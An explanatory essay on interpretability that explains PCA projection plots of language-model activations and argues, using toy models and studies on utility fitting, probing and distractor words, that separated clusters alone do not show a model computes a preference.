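# From PCA plots to causal mechanism: when separated activations show that a language model computes a preference

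## What does a projection plot of a model's activations show?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a score to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes very many intermediate values, which anyone with access to the model's weights can record. Interpretability researchers try to explain the model's output using these values.

Projection plots are a standard way to picture a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. To make one, researchers give the model many prompts, each asking for a choice between two options. For each prompt, they record a long list of activations, reduce it to two coordinates, and draw a dot coloured by the model's choice. If the two colours separate, the researchers may have located the model's preference, but the same separation can appear when they have not. Understanding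 why requires knowing where the activations come from and what the reduction to two coordinates does to them.

### From prompts to a table of numbers

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers. At each token position it holds a running vector of 2,560 numbers, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at a single position. Both add their output to the running vector and leave the rest of it in place:

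residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. When the answer is one of two tokens, such as the labels of two options, researchers often summarise the choice by the logit difference, which is one token's logit minus the other's. Its sign shows which token scored higher, and its size shows by how much.

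An activation is the vector that a model produces at one layer and one token position while processing a text. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations. An activation's coordinate along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Much of interpretability rests on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions, so that the coordinate measures how much of the concept is present. The hypothesis is useful but probably incomplete, since several studies have found concepts laid out along curves.

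A single prompt produces too many activations to plot at once, so researchers pick a layer and a position. For a prompt of 166 tokens, the residual stream vectors after Qwen's 36 layers alone total about 15 million numbers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave this model 4,588 prompts, each with a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later. Most prompts also stated a time horizon, from seconds to centuries, by which the reward had to count. In one pair of prompts, the model chose $20,000 in 6 months when the horizon was 8 months, and $500,000 in 10 years when the prompt gave no horizon. The team sampled 15 layers, five kinds of vector within a layer (the residual stream at three stages, the attention output and the MLP output) and 16 places in the prompt, for up to 1,200 combinations.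 Each combination gives a table with 4,588 rows, one per prompt, and 2,560 columns.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to reduce 2,560 columns to two. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces it with a ball on a spring. Three cameras film the ball from odd angles, and each records a horizontal and a vertical position, so every frame produces six numbers. But the ball only moves back and forth along one line. PCA recovers that line from the six columns by finding the direction in which the data vary most.

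Write x₁, …, xₙ for the rows of the table. The calculation then runs as follows.

1. Centre the data. Compute the mean row x̄ and subtract it from every row, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, and its other entries record how far two columns rise and fall together. (Many programs divide by n − 1, which alters neither the directions nor the shares below.)
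3. Take the eigenvectors of C. The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive, a unit vector that maximises this quantity must satisfy Cv = λv, and λ is then the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component, PC1. PC2 has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to PC1, and so on down.
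4. Compute each point's coordinates. The coordinate of row i on component k is vₖ · (xᵢ − x̄). A projection plot shows these coordinates for the first two or three components.
5. Compute the share of variance explained, λₖ divided by the sum of all the λs. This measures how much of the table's spread survives on that axis.

The share of variance each component explains varies widely between studies. At layer 31, on the word "assistant" that opens the model's turn in the chat template, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found 70.7% of the variance on PC1 and 16.3% on PC2, so a two-dimensional plot keeps 87% of the variance in the 2,560-dimensional activations. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked a different Qwen model to support or oppose statements on contested topics, and PC1 accounted for 26.3% of the variance at the layer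 they chose. A high share does not show that a component is important to the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' prompts on temporal preference all follow one rigid template and differ mainly in rewards, delays and horizons, which probably partly explains why two components capture so much of the variance.

PCA ranks directions only by variance. Shlens explicitly assumes that the directions of largest variance contain what the experimenter is looking for. That is reasonable for camera recordings of a ball on a spring, where the remaining variance is camera noise. But a language model's activations vary for many reasons, and the directions of largest variance may have nothing to do with the choice.

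### A model with two coordinates

A toy model shows the difficulty precisely. Its activations have only two coordinates, A and B. A varies with the prompt's wording, but nothing later in the model depends on it. B determines the output through a choice score of 5B, which is analogous to a logit difference. The model picks the first option when the score is positive and the second when it is negative.

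Suppose the researchers' prompts produce only two activations, (10, 1) and (−10, −1), equally often. The prompts in one wording all happen to lead to the first option, with a score of 5, and those in the other wording all lead to the second, with a score of −5. The mean is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. A has variance 100, B has variance 1 and their covariance is 10, so the covariance matrix has rows (100, 10) and (10, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the vector (10, 1) gives (1010, 101), which is 101 times the original vector. PC1 is therefore (10, 1)/√101, or about (0.995, 0.0995), with variance 101. The perpendicular direction has variance 0, so PC1 explains all the variance.

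The coordinate of (10, 1) on PC1 is (10 × 10 + 1 × 1)/√101 = √101, about 10.05, and that of (−10, −1) is about −10.05. The plot therefore shows two widely separated clusters that match the choices exactly. Almost all of the separation comes from A, which has no effect on the output. A contributes 9.95 of the 10.05 units between each cluster and the origin, and B contributes 0.10.

A closer look at the plot would not reveal this either. A second model could compute its score as 0.5A, so that its output depends only on wording and not on B. Given the same activations, it would also produce scores of 5 and −5. Its plot would have the same points, components and colours, because the plot shows the activations and the choices but not how the model computes the choices from the activations.

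### What the calculation takes in

None of the five steps uses the model's choices. PCA is an unsupervised method, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains as one that works from the inputs alone, with no labels to predict. This is an advantage of projection plots. A method that searches 2,560 dimensions for a direction that fits the choices may well find one by luck if there are few prompts. PCA doesn't search for such a direction, so when the clusters line up with the choices, the choice is correlated with one of the main ways in which these activations differ.

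The researcher chooses how to colour the points after computing the projection. Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted the same points from layer 31 twice, coloured once by the option the model chose and once by the time horizon in the prompt. At the marker that closes the user's turn, the two choices overlap heavily, while the horizons already form an ordered pattern. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", both colourings show clear structure. Either colouring alone would have given readers only one account of what the axis means. Other studies have coloured their points by different variables. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, the activations cluster by an option's position in the list, and PC1 mainly separates the first option from the later ones.

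A common check is to shuffle the labels that colour the points. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares activations for responses that a dataset had marked as chosen or rejected. The two clouds mostly overlapped, but their centres were well apart, and the gap closed when the researchers permuted the labels at random. They took this as confirmation of "genuine preference structure". The permutation supports only the narrower claim that the labels go with the activations more closely than chance would allow. The result would look the same if the chosen responses were also longer or more polite. The labels also came with the dataset, so they do not record choices that the model itself made.

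The components also depend on which prompts went into the table. In the invented model, suppose the researchers had kept the wording fixed and collected only (10, 1) and (10, −1). The mean is now (10, 0), the centred points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and PC1 is the B axis. The model is the same, but the plot now shows the direction that matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives a sense of how large this effect is in real models. It ran PCA on several hundred vectors, each representing a character the model had played, and needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

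The balance of the sample also affects how prominent a separation is in the plot. If two tight clusters lie a distance d apart and one holds a fraction p of the points, the gap between them contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d². That is 0.25d² for an even split but only 0.09d² when nine prompts in ten fall in the same cluster. Lu and colleagues selected 134 statements so that the model would support about as many as it opposed, and they note that their method assumes reasonably balanced data. The selection is legitimate and they report it, but it is part of the reason judgment is so prominent on their first component.

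Finally, the sign of a component is arbitrary. If v satisfies Cv = λv then so does −v, and Jolliffe and Cadima warn that coordinates can differ in sign between software packages. With (−10, −1)/√101 as PC1, the two clusters of the invented model trade places and nothing else changes. Lu and colleagues fix the sign of their axis by making positive values correspond to support. The problem is harder in figures with many panels. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) fits the components separately for each panel, so neither the axes nor their signs can be compared across panels.

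In plots by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, short horizons lie on the negative side of PC1 at one position in the prompt and on the positive side at another. They interpret this flip as an indication that the model's encoding of time is not yet stable. They align signs along each series of plots, but when a series runs through the layers at one fixed position, this matches each layer's sign to the next layer's and leaves the signs at different positions unrelated. The flip could therefore result from PCA's arbitrary choice of sign. Comparing the directions themselves, or fitting a single set of components to both positions together, would give better evidence. The team did fit shared components for some of its three-dimensional plots.

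### Four claims that a plot can suggest

Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive, not inferential, and some interpretability researchers treat it that way. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses the two leading components only for visualisation and derives no clustering statistic from them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise ask readers to treat their plots as "descriptive rather than inferential". Problems arise when researchers treat a description as a claim about mechanism. At least four different claims are involved, each stronger than the one before.

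1. Separation: activations from prompts where the model chose one option lie apart from activations where it chose the other.
2. Decodability: the activation is enough to predict the choice, on new prompts as well as on those in the sample.
3. Use: natural variation along the direction changes the model's output through later computation.
4. Preference: what the model uses is a preference between the options, and not some other quantity that also settles the answer.

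A projection plot can show that activations are separated for the given prompts at the given layer and position, but this separation may mean little. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the two choices are separable on the line break just after "assistant" even at layer 0, the first of 36 layers. That token is the same in every prompt, so the difference must have come from earlier in the text, and the model has done hardly any computation by then. The points more likely differ because something in the prompt correlates with the choice than because the model has already computed the choice.

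To test decodability, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a constant c, and it predicts the first option whenever w · x + c is positive. Training adjusts w and c to fit the known choices on part of the data, and researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out prompts. Unlike PCA, a probe is trained on the labels, so it can detect a difference too small to show on the leading components. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), two groups of activations overlap completely on PC1 and PC2, but a linear probe distinguishes them.

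Probes are often very accurate. In the study of temporal preference, they predicted whether a text leaned towards the short or the long term with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. This result calls for caution, because probes at layers 19 to 31 in the same study also recovered an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning steps, with about 95% accuracy. The researchers describe probing as a measure of how readable a concept is at a layer, whether or not that layer matters causally.

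In the invented model, a probe cannot show which direction the model uses. Probes on A alone, B alone, and PC1 each predict every choice, although only B influences the output. Testing the probes on held-out prompts of the same two types does not help, because the wording still matches the choice. The claim that a model uses a direction is about what would happen to the output if the value along that direction changed while the rest of the activation stayed the same, so researchers test it by intervening on the activation as the model runs.

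Even a successful intervention doesn't establish that the model computes a preference. Because the score is 5B, B determines the choice, but the formula doesn't specify what B encodes. B could encode how favourable the first option is to the model, but it could equally encode whether the prompt lists the safer option first, or which answer label an instruction in the prompt required. In each case, B would be decodable, the model would use it, and the plot of (10, 1) and (−10, −1) would be the same.

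## What would it mean for a model to compute a preference?

Whether B in the invented model is a preference depends on what B encodes, and researchers' prompts often leave this open for real models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000.

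Suppose an open model gives the same answers, and every prompt lists the money first, with the label "a", and the car second, with the label "b". Researchers plot the activations and get two clusters, one for each choice. The axis between the clusters could encode any of four things:

- a description of the options, such as how large the sum is
- an evaluation of them, meaning how favourable each one is to the model
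- a commitment, meaning which option the model has settled on
- the answer token that the model is about to write, "a" or "b"

In these prompts, the size of the sum, the model's evaluation of the options, its commitment to one of them and its answer always vary together. When the sum is large, the model evaluates the money more favourably, commits to it and answers "a". The plot would look the same whichever of the four the axis encoded, but only the evaluation is a preference in the sense of favouring one thing over another. A commitment often results from a preference, but a model instructed to take whatever comes first will commit to the first option without favouring it.

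### Changing the prompt to tell them apart

Researchers can separate the four by changing the prompt in ways that affect some of them but not others. The table starts from the prompt in which the model chooses $10,000 over the car.

| What the activation encodes | Swap the options, keep "a" first | Rename the labels "1" and "2" | Make the model favour the car, same options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: the sum is large | same | same | same |
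| Evaluation: the money is more favourable | same | same | reverses |
| Commitment: the money | same | same | becomes the car |
| Answer token: "a" | becomes "b" | becomes "1" | becomes "b" |

Evaluation and commitment behave alike in the table, so separating them takes finer changes to the prompt. If a new sentence makes the car somewhat more attractive, but not enough to win, the evaluation should shift while the commitment stays the same. An instruction to take the first option should change the commitment but not the evaluation. A prompt that mentions only the car can also produce an evaluation of it, but no commitment, because there is no choice to make yet.

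The table tracks each quantity as it applies to a particular option. Models may instead encode a comparison between positions in the list, and then the signs change when the options are swapped. For example, the invented model at (10, 1) picks the first option with a score of 5. The effect of swapping the options without changing their wording depends on what B encodes. If B encodes how much more favourable the first option is than the second, B becomes −1, the score becomes −5, and the model picks the same option as before, which is now second. If B encodes a leaning towards whichever option comes first, B stays at 1 and the model picks the other option.

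The swap doesn't rule out the possibility that B only describes the options. B would also go from 1 to −1 if it encoded whether the safer option comes first. To distinguish an evaluation from a description, researchers have to keep the options fixed and give the model a reason to favour the riskier one. An evaluation should then reverse, while a description should stay at 1. If B is a description, the invented model's choice would also stay the same, because only B affects it. In a real model, later layers could combine an unchanged description with the new reason and reverse the choice, so researchers need to check the coordinate as well as the answer.

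This last test also has a weakness, because the text that changes the preference is part of the prompt. A direction that follows the change might only encode that the prompt contains praise for risk. Changing the preference in different ways helps, but I doubt that any single prompt could rule out this explanation.

### From choices to utilities

To test whether an activation varies with a preference, researchers need to measure the preference without relying on the activation. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly the stated kind, since they ask the model, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" But the two kinds barely differ when a language model answers by choosing between two labels, and in their appendices they call the results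 revealed preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), the choice has more effect because the model goes on to complete the task it picks.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed models two outcomes at a time and required them to choose between the two with a one-letter answer. In most experiments they gave the model each prompt ten times, in both orders, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

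If such choices are complete (the model ranks any two outcomes or is indifferent between them) and transitive (whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z), a utility function can summarise them. This assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Real choices are noisy, so the team used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome o is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

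P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fitting means searching for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Suppose a language model chooses a car over a kayak 84% of the time, and the kayak over $10 also 84% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix every variance at ½, so that the denominator is 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, each gap between means is about 1. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so we can set the kayak's mean utility to 0, which puts the car at about 1 and the $10 at about −1. The fitted model then predicts that the language model will choose the car over the $10 with probability Φ(2), or about 98%, even though the fit didn't use that comparison.

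If the model's actual choices match that prediction, a single scale describes all three comparisons. But suppose it chose the $10 over the car 84% of the time. Its preferences would then run in a circle, and the best fit with equal variances would give all three outcomes the same utility. That fit predicts 50% for every pair, which is far from the model's actual choices. The accuracy of the fit therefore measures how coherent the choices are. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit was better for larger models, and that fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle in the largest ones.

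Coherent choices do not show that a model evaluates anything. A model that always picked the longer of two descriptions would have transitive choices, and the fitted utility would track length. The same problem affects the internal evidence in *Utility Engineering*, which trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations that the outcome produced on its own. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. Because the prompt contained only one outcome, the probes can't have relied on a choice between two options or on an answer letter. They could still have relied on features of the descriptions, because each outcome had one text and one utility. The probes by themselves show only that utilities are decodable, which is a weaker claim than Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that models contain "utility representations".

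### Does the question create the preference?

A model forced to choose also gives an answer when it has no preference. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it chose whichever option came first. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to answer, and they average over both orders, which turns it into an even split. As evidence, they show that utilities fit to averaged choices predict held-out choices better across many models. I think this justifies the averaging but doesn't establish the interpretation. A simple bias towards one label would produce the same improvement if it decided only the close calls.

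Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a more serious doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation*. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared the same countries in pairs, in both directions, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forces the model to lean one way, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such outputs in response to how the question is asked.

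Their other experiments support the same conclusion. On 180 survey questions, they reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of the full answer text. These changes often shifted the answers of five leading models by more than the standard deviation between the populations of different countries. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating job applicants' cover letters also changed some ratings considerably.

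One reply is that stability can be tested, and some preferences pass the test. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, differently phrased questions, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and after long passages of unrelated software engineering. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these variations. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances, and say their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

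However, the checks in *Utility Engineering* all kept the forced choice, and the ranking of countries disappeared when the forced choice was removed. It isn't obvious which format to trust more. GPT-4o may have no preference between the countries and break ties in a consistent way, or it may have a slight preference and also a trained habit of declaring all lives equal. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. In a projection plot, if the model would have answered "no preference" given the chance, the colour of its point may show only how it breaks ties, so it is worth offering a neutral answer before plotting.

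### Is a coherent pattern of choice enough?

On one view, a model has a preference, whatever happens inside it, if its choices are coherent and stay the same when the format changes. Decision theorists have long reconstructed an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices alone, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that people explained each other's behaviour through beliefs and desires long before anyone could look inside a brain. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that coherent utilities mean that value systems have emerged "in a meaningful sense".

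The view can be checked without access to a model's activations, but people expect more of a preference than consistent answers to questions about it. For example, someone who prefers saving pandas to saving cockroaches will usually work harder to save pandas.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, which predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Each model then wrote texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the texts without seeing the outcomes. The text written for the preferred outcome won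 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not distinguishable from chance.

Texts written after a direct appeal for maximum effort won 76.8% of comparisons with texts from the ordinary prompt, so the ordinary texts could have been better. Models also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, and those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts from a prompt with no cause. A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the study for a general audience, objected that models can probably tell that the sponsor is fictional. The reply was that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did have an effect.

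I find the result convincing as evidence against inferring a general motive from coherent choices, but it is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. The example prompt in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* includes the instruction "Focus solely on the essay topic", which may discourage the model from giving the cause any weight, and developers had probably trained models to resist the harmful causes. Mazeika and colleagues also found some transfer beyond forced choices. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Someone who thinks a preference is a disposition to choose can accept both findings.

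### An evaluation that helps to cause the choice

On a more demanding view, a model computes a preference only if it has an internal state that represents how good an option is and helps produce the choice. Gilg and colleagues call this an evaluative representation. In their example, representing an ice cream as good is an evaluation, while representing it as cold is a description. They look for a direction in the model's activations with three properties: it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, the activation along it for a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it changes what the model chooses.

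These criteria address much of what coherence leaves open. A description of the options can predict choices, but it should not change when the preference changes and the options stay the same. If a direction follows the preference but has no influence on the output, steering along it should leave the output unchanged.

B in the invented model could meet all three criteria even if it encoded a commitment, meaning a decision already made. It would still predict the choice, reverse when the preference reversed, and change the choice when researchers changed it. The experiment therefore also needs to be designed to separate preferences from commitments. Gilg and colleagues fit their direction to activations from prompts that contain a single task, with no rival option and no answer label. This removes most of the problem, but perhaps not all, since a model reading a single request may still be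 deciding whether to comply.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, one of Gilg's co-authors, discusses a closely related distinction in his article *Directive Content*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he asks what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as having a certain value. A commitment resembles the instruction, and an evaluation resembles the description. Both can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not show which one a model has. His forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI* weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems, and uses cases from AI to assess proposed conditions for desire.

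One could require both the internal state and the pattern of behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats internal representations as insufficient for beliefs and desires, and also examines whether language models have robust dispositions to act. On such an account, Zhou and Ackerman's result would be evidence against a desire even if researchers had found an evaluative representation, because the disposition seems not to extend beyond the choice itself.

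### When does an activation represent anything?

We need a separate standard for when an activation represents something, whether that is a preference or the number of a noun. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. The activation must carry information about a property of the input, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. For example, if a model encodes a singular subject as plural and then writes "are", the activation misrepresents the subject, and this error explains why the model chose the wrong verb.

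Misrepresentation is harder to make sense of for preferences than for grammatical number. The subject of a sentence is singular or plural whatever the model computes, but there may be no fact about how favourable a car is to the model apart from the model's states and choices. One option is to judge the activation against the model's other choices in the same context. If the model reliably took the car but turned it down once, when the activation encoded a low value for it, it would be reasonable to call that activation mistaken.

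*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion, partly because a representation that is mostly inaccurate can still support success in a particular domain. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the account less general. This second objection is partly persuasive for preferences. If a direction counted as representing value when the model picked between essays, but as representing nothing when it picked between policies, it would be weak grounds for saying that the model computes preferences.

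Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The representation should be accurate, coherent (it shouldn't mark a sentence and its negation as both true), uniform across topics, and used by the model to produce its output. They argue for looking inside models partly because the usual behavioural methods work poorly. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for correct forecasts, but a language model can't receive the payment and may not care about it.

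Three of these standards carry over to preference fairly directly. Coherence becomes transitivity, which utility fitting tests. Uniformity means that the same direction represents preferences over money, tasks and policies, and use keeps its meaning. Accuracy does not carry over directly, so its substitute is agreement with the preferences that researchers measure from choices.

### Where a projection plot bears on the question

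If coherent choices are enough for a model to have a preference, a projection plot of its activations is irrelevant. The evidence is the model's answers, which the researchers had before they computed any components, and the preference would be just as real if the colours in the plot overlapped completely.

The plot matters more to those who require an internal state, but it bears only on their weakest conditions. Clusters that match the choices are some evidence for Gilg and colleagues' requirement that the direction predict preferences, and for Harding's information requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a plot in which true and false claims separate along an arrow, and they treat the separation as a reason to investigate whether the difference captures truth or some other property. Projecting several topics onto the same components could add some evidence of uniformity, but no arrangement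 of the points can show whether the model uses the information.

A plot can be more informative if researchers present each pair of options in eight prompts, using every combination of two orders, two sets of labels, and the presence or absence of a context that reverses the preference. If the points cluster by chosen option across all eight prompts, neither the answer token nor a fixed description of the options can explain the clusters. Colouring the points by the fitted utility gap, measured separately in each context, may help distinguish evaluation from commitment. An evaluation should spread the points out in order of the gap, while a commitment should gather them into two groups regardless of the gap's size, unless the model commits more firmly when the gap is large.

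## Why might activations separate by choice when the model does not use the difference?

In the invented model, the plot separates by choice mainly because every prompt in one wording leads to the same option. Suppose the researchers rewrite the prompts so that each wording leads to each option equally often. The activations are now (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). A and B no longer vary together, PC1 is the A axis, and each cluster along it contains both choices in equal numbers. The original match between clusters and choices therefore came from how the researchers had written the prompts.

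In real activations, many properties of a prompt can act as A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a network's features often correlate or partly overlap, but PCA makes its components perpendicular. One component can therefore blend several properties, any of which may be the one that matches the choices.

### Properties of the prompt that go with the choice

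Option order is a common cause of this separation. If the safer option usually comes first and the model usually picks it, the activations will separate by choice even if they only encode which option is where. If a model accepts most requests about cooking and declines most requests about chemistry, activations that cluster by topic will also appear to cluster by decision. Format can have the same effect if the prompts that favour one option happen to be lists and the others are paragraphs.

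The answer letter is harder to avoid. If researchers record activations at the answer itself, the letter is already in the model's input, so the activations will differ by letter even if the model picked at random. If they record just before the answer, the last layers have to encode the letter because the model is about to write it. The model uses that difference, but only to produce the letter.

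A wider range of options also makes the quantity that varies across them more likely to dominate PC1. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width R has variance R²/12, so doubling the range quadruples the variance. If an open model shared GPT-4o's preferences between a car and money, prompts offering the car against either $10 or $1 million would produce two clusters that matched its choices perfectly, but the axis separating them might encode only the size of the sum. Sums near $3,000, where GPT-4o had no consistent preference, would be a harder test because size would predict the choice less well.

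### An irrelevant word takes over

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues created this problem deliberately in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). At the time, researchers hoped to find out what a language model knows by searching its activations for structure, without labelled answers. The team completed each film review in two ways, once calling it "positive" and once "negative". They recorded activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

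The two versions differ in the answer word, and this difference would have dominated the analysis. The team therefore standardised each version's activations separately, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They then took the difference between each review's two activations, ran PCA on these differences and classified the reviews by the sign of PC1. With ordinary prompts, this method recovered the reviews' sentiment with high accuracy.

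Next they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%, and PC1 now sorted the reviews by the added word. K-means clustering failed in the same way. Sentiment was still visible in a three-dimensional plot, but less prominently than the added word.

The result implies that the added word changed how the activations differed between "positive" and "negative". Subtraction does not remove this interaction. It would have removed the word's effect if "Banana" had only added a fixed vector to the activation, because both versions of a review contained the word.

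A more elaborate method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe whose outputs are consistent, as beliefs should be. Its probabilities for the positive and negative versions of a review should add up to one, and they should not both be near 50%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the reviews can meet these conditions. For example, let h be 1 for "Banana" reviews and 0 for "Shed" reviews. A probe that outputs h for the positive version and 1 − h for the negative version always gives one version a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. In the experiment, many runs of the method produced probes that identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

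The researchers also tried distractors that are more likely to occur in real data. When the prompt reported that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, the methods found her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the activations may instead encode only whether Alice's word matches the answer word. The match would occur in the positive version of the prompt when she says "positive" and in the negative version when she says "negative", so the difference between the versions would change sign with her opinion.

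In an experiment on topics, half of the texts were about companies, and Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The plot showed four clusters, separated by the correct answer and by whether the text was about a company. PCA still classified most of the company texts correctly, so a visible split by topic does not always prevent correct classification. Separation also depended on the prompt format. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, true and false answers formed no clear clusters under the standard prompt, but they separated somewhat more when the prompt asked for a literal reading.

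These experiments show that the most prominent difference need not be the one researchers are looking for, but they don't show that the model ignored every distractor. The prompt with Alice's opinion included the claim that everyone copies her answers, so the model may well have used her opinion. "Banana" has no bearing on a film review, but it would take an intervention to establish that the model's answer didn't depend on the word.

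### A few very large values

Some misleading patterns come from the scale of the activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few coordinates with values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, these values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The model depends on them because they act as constant bias terms and draw attention to their tokens. But they stay largely the same whatever the input, so they carry little information about a choice.

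Because variance depends on squared distances, a few extreme values can determine PC1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models on ordinary text. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Because PC1 held so much of the variance, one reconstruction of Qwen's activations captured 99.96% of the total while missing 33% of the variance outside PC1.

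Those measurements pool many token positions. A plot of choices usually takes one position per prompt, and centring removes any value that is the same in every row. But one of the large values can still distort the plot if it appears at the chosen position in some prompts and not others, for example because one wording puts its first full stop there. Averaging over tokens can also distort the plot. If one token has the value 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest have about 0, the average is about 20 for a text of 50 tokens and about 10 for a text of 100, so the averaged coordinate depends on the text's length.

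*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* correlates PC1 with the overall size of each activation vector, then repeats PCA after rescaling every vector to length 1. Rescaling removes differences in overall size, but vectors dominated by a single coordinate still point along it, so researchers should also drop that coordinate and plot the rest.

### Arches from a single variable

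PCA can also turn one continuous variable into a two-dimensional shape. Suppose the prompts differ only in a quantity t, which runs from 0 to 1, and that similar values of t produce similar activations. In an idealised case, the coordinates on the first two components are proportional to

PC1 = cos(πt) and PC2 = cos(2πt)

Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, the points lie on the parabola PC2 = 2(PC1)² − 1. They start at (1, 1), pass through (0, −1) when t is ½, and end at (−1, 1). If the model picks one option when t is below ½ and the other when it is above, the two colours occupy opposite arms of the arch. Any choice that switches at some value of t would divide the arch in the same way. The prompts varied only in t, although the plot may look like two groups with a transition between them and a second axis that distinguishes moderate cases from extreme ones.

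Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) uses a method related to PCA to analyse the horseshoe shape in votes from the United States House of Representatives, and traces it to an underlying order in data where only the distances between near neighbours are informative. In neuroscience, smooth signals also produce wave-like components, even when the signals don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that plots of such components often have shapes that seem interpretable.

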